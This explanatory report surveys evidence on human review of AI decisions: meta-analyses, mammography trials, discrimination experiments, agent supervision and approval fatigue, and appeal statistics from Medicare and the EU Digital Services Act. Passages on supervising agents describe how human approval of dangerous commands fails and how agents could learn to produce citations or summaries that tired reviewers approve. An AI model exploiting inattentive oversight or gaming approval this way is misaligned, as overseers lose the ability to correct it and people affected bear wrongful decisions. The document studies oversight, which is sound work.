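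| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks of creating something | +0.19 (not statistically different from zero) |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

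The first two rows explain why people can disagree about whether human involvement works in the same system. An agency whose caseworkers used to decide everything will do better once they start using an AI, but one that already has an accurate machine will usually do worse if it lets people overrule it. Human review of an automated decision is much closer to the second case. It also involves choosing between options, a type of task on which combinations of humans and AI did worse.

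The last two rows matter most for the future of human review. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with three tasks from one research group, which kept the screen, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time, and the two together 90 percent. A possible explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. If so, as machines overtake people on more tasks, reviewers will be unable to add anything on those tasks unless they have information that the machine lacks.

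Explaining the AI's answer or showing its confidence made no significant difference on average. This is a problem for the many policies that rely on explanations to make oversight meaningful.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 106 experiments and suggests a reason. Participants usually had no chance to learn, since the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases without practice, and only ten papers included conditions in which participants found out whether their answers were right. When participants received explanations and this feedback, humans and AI together tended to beat the better of the two working alone (*g* = 0.30). With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.31).

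The positive estimate is uncertain, and no experiment in the set varied feedback while holding everything else constant, so the difference may have other causes. Berger and colleagues are right, though, that a person who never learns the outcome cannot discover when an explanation is misleading. Many reviewers are in that position. For example, a caseworker who wrongly upholds a refusal never learns of the mistake if the claimant gives up.

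### Wrong suggestions and missing warnings

Since 2022, medical researchers have measured automation bias in more detail. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several of their experiments. In one, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

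At these rates, under the earlier break-even formula, the least experienced readers would reduce errors only if the machine were wrong in more than about half of cases, and the most experienced only if it were wrong in more than about 28 percent. Real screening systems are wrong far less often. The rates may not carry over to a clinic, because readers there see wrong suggestions less often than in this experiment, and because nobody's health depended on the experiment's answers. The experiment does show that more experienced readers are less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, though they still sometimes do.

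The absence of a warning can mislead people too. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent when they worked alone and 39 percent when they had the AI. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included unusually many cases that the AI got wrong. Still, a reviewer given a list of problems the AI has flagged may search less carefully for those it missed, which is the error that matters most to someone whose evidence a machine has overlooked.

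People also defer to errors made by other people. When researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert, it harmed their accuracy to a similar extent. Psychologists use the term anchoring for the general tendency to stay too close to an answer seen first, even when there is reason to move away from it. Anchoring can also affect a traditional appeal, in which one official reconsiders a colleague's refusal. Replacing the first official with a machine does not remove the second official's deference, though it may not increase it.

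### Whether overseers prevent discrimination

Lawmakers often want a human in the process to stop a machine from treating groups unequally. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this approach by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. First, 528 members of the public did timed sums and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Each professional then chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people, as if hiring or lending to them.

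One group of professionals chose alone. A second had recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third had recommendations from a "generic" AI that took both into account and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to each characteristic.

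The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that tendency but did not reduce bias over nationality. The discriminatory AI led them to discriminate against women instead, and also against Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals were reluctant to take the AI's advice, so automation bias is an unlikely explanation. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. They partly followed their own preferences, which mattered as much with the AI as without it. The AI's weak influence on each choice still changed which group lost out overall. A reviewer looking at any one choice would have had trouble seeing this, just as the head of the research group could not see from one declined meeting that her agent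 was turning away students.

The experiment's pay scheme makes the overseers look worse. They were paid according to how well the chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned more by always following the AI, even the discriminatory one. The experiment therefore tested whether professionals prevent discrimination while doing their ordinary job, as most overseers must, rather than whether someone assigned specifically to find it could do so. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override an AI.

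*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) recommends that decision-makers have access to data on their own performance and potential biases, and that organisations keep monitoring outcomes. Both recommendations fit the evidence better than adding another reviewer.

### Checking the work of language models and agents

Reviewers can easily tell a risk score or a marked spot on an X-ray apart from their own thinking. Language models are harder to check because they produce arguments, and a wrong argument can be as well written as a right one.

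In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through complicated written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Doctors with the model scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 percent, so the doctors gained almost nothing from access to a more accurate tool. The trial did not establish why, though its published report suggests that some doctors asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so doctors who use them in the same way may now be giving up even more accuracy.

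Another trial is relevant to the White House Blueprint's idea of training people to resist automation bias. All 44 doctors in it had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The researchers gave half of them unaltered advice from a language model and the other half advice with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. The doctors who received the planted errors reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect the doctors from automation bias.

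Agents make review harder because they hand over finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with the help of an agent. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a silent defect, meaning a fault that caused no error message. The researchers recorded what participants did, where they looked and how confident they felt. Participants who missed silent defects were often highly confident. Some made only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have revealed the fault, and others saw such evidence but misread it.

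A benefits reviewer could fail in all three ways. The reviewer might make only generic checks, such as whether the agent's refusal letter has the right name, date and legal reference, and a wrongful refusal will pass these. The reviewer might not open the claimant's photograph to see whether the payslip is legible, which would reveal the mistake. Or the reviewer might open it but misread the evidence, assuming that the agent must have had some other reason to refuse. The first of these failures is probably the easiest to prevent, because an office can tell reviewers which documents they must open.

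An agent may also make errors in steps that its final output does not show. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for supervising agents while they work, which brings approval fatigue and loss of skill.

It would be unfair to expect reviewers of AI to catch every error, since scientists reviewing one another's papers also miss many. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a test in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68 percent did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions. Efforts to improve reviewers' work have generally had only small effects. A human reviewer who catches a third of a machine's serious errors may therefore be doing about as well as a typical peer reviewer.

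Adding more AI checkers may help little, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The same paper reports that a panel of nine AI judges, drawn from seven families of models, was worth only about two independent votes. The mistakes of people and AIs seem to overlap less. When a human audit and an AI agent each checked 340 statistical claims, they agreed on 86 percent, and a third check of the disagreements found errors on both sides. This is some further support for having a person and an AI judge a case separately, as in the hybrid confirmation tree.

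### Why the Swedish mammography trial went better

The clearest success comes from breast-cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. With AI, the software first gave each mammogram a risk score. According to Lund University, the score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram, and the software also marked suspicious areas for them to examine.

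Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer, so the extra detection did not bring more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. That difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that screening with AI was not appreciably worse on this measure. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent, according to Sánchez.

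This differed in several ways from the experiments that went badly. The readers were radiologists doing their normal work. Their task was well defined, and they could check a marked area by looking at it, whereas checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests that this difference may explain why AI has helped doctors detect things but not reason about complicated cases, though nobody has tested the explanation directly. The software also worked well, unlike the fake product that misled the 27 radiologists in 12 of 40 cases.

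The way the hospitals used the AI probably also mattered. They stopped having two radiologists read every low-risk image and gave the second reading to the women most likely to need it. An institution could copy this by sending its riskiest refusals to two caseworkers and the rest to one, but it would need a reliable risk score and a way to find out what it had missed. Screening programmes eventually learn of many missed cancers because the women fall ill, whereas a benefits office won't find out that it wrongly refused a claimant unless she appeals or the office follows up.

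The trial also doesn't show that the radiologists were good at catching the AI's mistakes. It compared two complete ways of screening, and the one with AI could have come out ahead even if the radiologists missed most of the cancers that the software missed. The overall result is what matters to a patient, but the value of a right to contest a decision depends almost entirely on how well the reviewer catches the machine's errors.

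Another mammography study shows that results depend heavily on the setting. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They found 81 percent of the cancers without AI and 75 percent with it. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed. The share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 67 to 86 percent.

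The original screening, in which cancer was rare, had found only 61 percent of the same cancers but cleared 98 percent of the healthy women. The radiologists in the study seem to have looked harder and flagged more images because so many showed cancer. The AI, which its makers had tuned for ordinary screening, partly offset this tendency.

Appeals are more like the study than like ordinary screening, because an unusually high share of appealed decisions are mistaken. An AI assistant tuned to ordinary claims could therefore make an appeals reviewer too ready to uphold a refusal. This is an inference from radiology, but an office could check it by testing its assistant on past appeals before giving it to reviewers.

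### From advice before a decision to an appeal after it

In nearly all of these experiments, a person receives a machine's advice and then decides. More than 95 percent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined worked this way. A right to contest is different because the human review comes after the machine has decided and the person affected has objected, often with new facts.

Green extends his conclusion to reviews carried out after a decision, reasoning that the reviewer must still judge whether to override an algorithm, which people do badly. This argument is plausible when the reviewer has only the information the machine used, but much weaker when the claimant supplies new evidence, such as a payslip that was missing from the file.

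A proper appeal might also take half an hour, whereas participants in the skin-cancer experiment spent about five seconds on each picture with the AI's probabilities in front of them. The appellant also argues against the machine's answer, which could counteract anchoring by giving the reviewer a reason to look for a particular mistake. But a reviewer employed by the institution may not want to reverse its decisions. The professionals who told Gaudeul and colleagues that they put their company first were not handling appeals, but they would presumably have the same loyalties if they were.

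One part of the work by Tschandl and colleagues comes fairly close to a reconsideration. Eleven dermatologists reviewed suspicious cases they had earlier handled in person, this time with the AI's probabilities, without being told that the patients were their own. Their rate of correct diagnoses rose from 55.6 to 75.0 percent. In 7 of 45 decisions about harmless lesions, they switched from removing the lesion to monitoring it. The experiment differs from a reconsideration because a machine was giving a second opinion on a human decision, and no patient had challenged anything.

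*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that controlled studies of oversight mostly use made-up checking tasks and indirect measures of success, and that much of the remaining literature is conceptual. An experiment on appeals would need realistic case files with known correct answers. Researchers could give only some reviewers the claimant's own account, and vary whether reviewers saw the machine's reasons before or after forming a view. They would also need to include some claimants whose new facts are false, because a reviewer who believed everyone would correct every wrongful refusal without being able to tell true claims from false ones.

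## How people supervise AI agents and whether they can still take over

Experiments on reviewers rarely last more than a session or two, but someone who supervises an AI agent at work may do it every day for months. Most records of such supervision come from programming, which accounts for nearly half the agent actions in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Programmers have some advantages over a benefits reviewer because they usually asked for the work themselves, can run the result to see whether it works, and have to deal with the consequences if it doesn't. However, most of what an agent asks them to approve is harmless, so some inattention is sensible.

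### How supervising agents could wear people out

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that supervising an agent gradually damages the abilities that supervision requires. An agent may ask for permission many times in a session, for example to run a command or edit a file. Most requests are harmless, so people get used to approving them and stop reading them closely, a pattern called approval fatigue. The agent also produces plans and results faster than anyone can read them. And because supervisors do less of the underlying work, they get worse at it and become less able to recognise a bad plan.

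Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by whether users approve of what they do. A tired supervisor may approve a confident summary that an alert one would have questioned. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour such summaries, which make careless approval even easier. In a benefits office, an agent could learn, without anyone intending it, to cite a regulation in refusal letters whether or not it applies, because reviewers approve letters that cite one.

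The evidence for these steps is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues cite measurements of people accepting wrong advice, of doctors performing worse without AI after using it for a while, and of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. For programmers who supervise agents, they rely largely on the programmers' own accounts and on research into their shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do exactly what its plan says. The claim that supervising agents erodes people's skills in the same way is an inference from these other cases, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop only as "potential".

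### Approvals, interruptions and switched-off prompts

Usage data test the first step more directly. Anthropic studied its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026, when the agent asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

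Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns versus 5 percent for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That would be a reasonable way to supervise, but an interruption does not always mean the user caught a mistake. In 32 percent of interruptions the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Also, people who disliked the tool had probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

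On Anthropic's platform for other companies' software, a person was involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This partly makes up for the lower human involvement, although Claude may not have asked at the right moments. Only 0.8 percent of all actions appeared to be irreversible. Claude made these classifications itself, and Anthropic could not see whether its customers' staff checked the work later.

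By the summer of 2026, users were approving 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of sessions started with the requests switched off. But when the agent presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected it 39 percent of the time. Users can reject a plan over taste as well as safety, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the figures suggest that people pay more attention to one substantial question than to a long series of small ones.

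A careful person might also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were safe. To find out how closely people were reading, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Anthropic ran the same commands through an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of them. Anthropic's published totals imply the following breakdown.

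| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column matters most for human review. Of the 116 dangerous commands the automated check missed, the testers caught six. Having the testers review every command the check let through would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

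Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, though the people who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start. The testers also had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing permission requests with its own product, so an independent replication would be valuable. But even if real supervisors caught three times the testers' 13.6 percent, they would still miss most dangerous commands.

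In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. The agent goes back to asking for approval if the check blocks it three times in a row or twenty times in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People may do this better than the testers did, because they will get fewer requests and know that each one matters.

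### Reviewing code over months

Programmers who want to change shared software usually submit a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can examine before it takes effect. Examining a pull request is more like reviewing an agent's decision than approving single commands is, because the reviewer sees finished work.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in open-source projects over seven months. The approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

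Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust does, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But a reviewer who finds fewer faults will also approve more and comment less. The study didn't measure code quality directly, and developers updated the agents during the study period. The results are compatible with approval fatigue but don't establish it.

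Some agent-written code gets no human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for who had contributed the code. The clearest drop was among people who ran fleets of agents. Before agents were available, colleagues already reviewed only about half of these people's work, and the rate later fell below 30 percent.

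The most detailed record comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, although the researchers could not attribute the whole increase to AI. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-written.

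The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. Over the same period, the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

By these figures, people looked at more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no human looked at grew about ninefold.

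Even so, the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. On an optimistic reading, the company stopped having people review a large part of its code without obvious harm, so perhaps much of that review had been unnecessary or the AI reviewers did it just as well. If so, an institution could move its reviewers to the cases where they make a difference. People also showed no sign of looking less closely at the AI-written changes they did review. These changes received about 9 percent more human comments than the same developer's other work in the same month.

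Counts of reverted changes may understate problems, because developers revert a change only when somebody notices a fault and decides to undo it. The counts miss faults that nobody has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain in five years. He and colleagues also looked for extra bug fixes soon after AI-written changes and found none, but they claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

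A low, steady overturn rate in a benefits office would be even less reassuring than the company's low, steady revert rate, because wrongful refusals are harder to notice than faulty software. The overturn rate would stay low even if reviewers stopped reading the files.

### Longer tasks behind each approval

Reviewers also have more work to check at a time as models complete longer tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes successfully half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

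The 27 hours are the time a skilled person would need, not the time the agent runs. Agents often work much faster than people, and users interrupt them. The median Claude Code turn in Anthropic's study lasted about 45 seconds, and even among the longest 0.1% of turns, 45 minutes was typical only by January 2026. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) mentions a much longer run, in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked for 25 hours.

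The exact horizon is uncertain because METR has to estimate how long people take to complete the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions, but that a plausible error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

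For a reviewer, the time a person would need to do a task matters more than the time the agent takes. A reviewer with half an hour to check work that would take a person 27 hours has less than 2 percent of the time needed to redo it, and the agent fails about half the time on tasks of that length. Half an hour may be enough if the work is a program with good tests. It is less likely to be enough when success is a matter of judgment, and models are also weaker at such tasks. METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding whether a claimant had a good reason for missing a deadline is closer to these tasks than to writing a program with good tests.

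### Ways to keep supervisors attentive

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to treat a supervisor's attention as scarce. An agent could group related actions for a person to judge together, and software could check anything that needs no judgment. For consequential steps, the supervisor would either write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Employers would limit shifts, rotate staff, and stop rewarding people for the number of cases they approve. They would also not let anyone who benefits from an approval act as a supervisor.

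Their most useful suggestion for a benefits office is probably to plant known errors in the agent's work and count how many the reviewer catches. Airport security does something similar by adding images of fake threats to luggage X-rays. The office could then measure how often reviewers correct wrong decisions, a rate the cost model had to assume. If it also included decisions it knew to be correct, it could measure how often reviewers wrongly change those. It could use the two rates to calculate its own break-even point.

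These measures have drawbacks. Monitoring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to punish them. Supervisors may also learn to catch the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. There is some evidence that people dislike systems that make them think before accepting an AI's answer, so a company that competes on convenience has reason to leave these features out.

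One objection to the whole argument is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to have authorised, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt agents more often gives some support to the view that people will adapt.

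Better explanations and logs would help, as Mitchell and colleagues accept, but they may not be the full solution that others expect. A tired supervisor may not read them, and an explanation can mislead. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, explanations made no significant difference on average.

A third view is that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people intend, will make supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that the approval of inattentive users is a poor guide for training. Even if such AI arrived, it would not settle disputes between a claimant and the office, because the claimant may object to what the office intends.

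AI could also watch for signs that a supervisor's attention is slipping, or supervise other agents directly. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment that gives a reason for caution. Anthropic had Claude run a small vending-machine shop, which lost money. With improved models and a second agent acting as chief executive, it did much better in the company's own offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Models have improved since that 2025 trial, but an institution would still need to test its AI supervisor on its own cases.

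### Taking over when the system fails

People who take over from an automated system must be able to do the work themselves, which is harder than spotting an error in it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that as a system takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and lose track of what it is doing. They then have to step in when it fails, often in an unusual situation that would challenge someone in full practice. Bainbridge thought that the most reliable systems might need the most investment in training, because their operators would have the fewest chances to learn on the job.

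A study of colonoscopy provides some evidence that this can happen to experienced professionals within months. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which Mitchell and colleagues cite, examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during the procedure. It covered only colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of about a fifth.

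This was an observational study that compared different patients at different times, so a change in workload or in the patients' health could explain some of the fall. The doctors may also have been as skilled as ever but searched less carefully because they had become used to having growths pointed out. The result would be the same for a patient examined without AI, but the remedy would differ, because a lapse in effort might disappear after a few weeks without the AI. The study did not follow the doctors long enough to find out. It also did not cover trainees, who might never acquire the skill.

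Mitchell and colleagues propose regular work without AI as a remedy for skill loss. Appeals could provide some of this practice if reviewers read the claimant's documents and reach a view before opening the agent's analysis, as caseworkers would have to do in an outage. Signing the agent's draft gives them no such practice. Properly honouring the right to contest decisions could therefore help an institution keep staff who can take over from the agent, although people who see only disputed cases may forget how to handle ordinary ones quickly.

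A failure of ordinary software in July 2024 shows how much depends on what people still do by hand. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many family doctors in England lost the system that held their appointments and patient records, and NHS England said that practices could use paper records and handwritten prescriptions. The doctors could work this way because they still examined patients and chose treatments every day. Delta Air Lines had more trouble, even though it had aircraft and crews. The software that matched them could not catch up with the disruption, even with staff helping by hand, and the airline cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

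A benefits office whose agents decide its claims would be more like Delta than like the doctors. The cost model assumes 10 million decisions a year, or about 40,000 each working day. If the agents failed, 31 reviewers spending half an hour on each case could decide about 500 a day. Even if all 31 were excellent caseworkers, they could decide only the most urgent 1 percent of cases, and everyone else would have to wait. The office could protect far more people by adopting a rule in advance that existing payments continue until the agents are working again.

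## How often people ask for a human and what review changes

The office in the cost model needed only 31 reviewers, on the assumption that people would ask for a human in 1 percent of cases. Health insurers and social media platforms publish records of how often people contest their decisions and how often they win. Most of these records mix machine decisions with human ones, so they are better evidence of how people use a right to contest than of how they react to AI.

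### What people say they want

British surveys find strong support for a right to appeal. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute commissioned a nationally representative survey of 3,513 UK residents. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72 percent would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulation covered it. UKAuthority's *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* reports that 65 percent of respondents to the same survey said procedures for appealing decisions would make them more comfortable. Sixty-one percent said the same about more information on how AI had contributed to a decision.

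The question was about comfort, which is quite different from wanting a human to decide. An appeals procedure need not involve a person, and someone who is glad it exists may never use it.

*Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) describes a poll that measured distrust more directly. It surveyed more than 2,000 UK adults for the innovation charity Nesta. Only 40 percent trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, and 41 percent believed that AI is dangerous and that the public sector should not use it. People in the second group presumably want humans to make public decisions, but the 41 percent figure is only a rough measure of that preference because the statement combines a belief about danger with support for a ban.

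Attitudes also depend on the task. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* reports that people appreciate AI being used to assess cancer risk, and that safeguards such as human oversight make them more comfortable with AI in general. This suggests that they accept AI working alongside a doctor, but not that they want it to replace the doctor. The users who felt less judged by the therapy chatbot Woebot come closer to preferring AI.

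### How often people appeal and how often they win

Some of the best records come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many Americans receive their Medicare cover. For some treatments, doctors must get the insurer's approval in advance, which is called prior authorisation. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of those they reconsidered. The appeals came to about 0.9 percent of all decisions, close to the 1 percent in the cost model.

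Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, requires approval for far fewer services. In 2022 people appealed 6.4 percent of its refusals, and only 28.7 percent of those appeals succeeded.

Medicaid, the public programme for Americans on low incomes, pays private insurers to manage care for many of its members. These insurers reversed 47 percent of the refusals that people appealed in 2025, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). They do not have to publish the number of appeals, so an insurer that reports reversing 0 percent may have rejected every appeal or received none.

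The numbers are much larger under the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 20 requires online platforms to let users contest moderation decisions free of charge. Platforms may fully automate the first decision, but they may not decide complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise those decisions. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exceptions for contracts or consent.

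Users contested 165 million decisions in the Digital Services Act's first two years, and platforms reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculated from the largest platforms' own reports that they reversed 39.1 percent of 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025. The rate was 9.6 percent at YouTube, 46.2 percent at TikTok and 93.5 percent at the online shop SHEIN. Differences this large probably reflect the kinds of decisions people contest and how each company counts complaints more than how accurate its moderation is.

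TikTok reported removing about 112 million items in the EU in those six months, according to Global Dating Insights' *TikTok*, and it decided 15.4 million complaints, or roughly one for every seven removals. The true request rate may differ somewhat because some complaints concern other decisions, such as account suspensions.

The last column of the table multiplies the first two figures to show what share of all adverse decisions people got reversed by appealing.

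| System | Adverse decisions appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Adverse decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |
| TikTok in the EU, second half of 2025 | about 14% | 46.2% | about 6% |

TikTok would need about 9,600 full-time reviewers to spend half an hour on each of the 15.4 million complaints it received in six months, and about 320 to spend one minute on each. Article 20 does not set a minimum time for human review, and compliance seems weak. KPMG compared the independent audits that the law requires and found that auditors gave their most negative opinions on content moderation duties, with complaint handling under Article 20 among the worst.

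### Why few people appeal when so many appeals succeed

Users who lose a complaint to a platform can appeal to an independent dispute body such as Appeals Centre Europe, but the centre has said that most people do not know it exists, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. Maynard counted only 14,989 disputes taken to such bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms had decided.

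Others know they can appeal but cannot spare the effort. KFF describes insurance appeals as complicated and time-consuming for patients and the doctors who help them. Sick patients may accept a different treatment or pay for the original one, even if they have a good case.

People may also appeal only when they expect to win. Traditional Medicare's figures for 2022 fit this explanation. People appealed 1.5 percent of refusals for certain medical equipment and won 63.9 percent of those appeals, whereas they appealed 19.6 percent of refusals for ambulance transport and won 26.3 percent.

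Medicare Advantage fits less well with the idea that people appeal only their strongest cases. Among large insurers, Kaiser had both the smallest share of refusals appealed, 1.6 percent, and the lowest success rate on appeal, 51.0 percent. Across all Medicare Advantage plans, the share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.5 percent in 2024, yet insurers still reversed more than eight in ten of those they reviewed on appeal. If earlier appellants had brought only the strongest cases, the additional appeals should have been weaker. The steady success rate suggests that many refusals nobody appeals would also be reversed on review, although the mix of treatments may have changed over those years.

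An appeal can succeed even when the insurer's first refusal was reasonable given the file it had. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a required document. In that case, the appeal succeeded because it let the patient add to the file.

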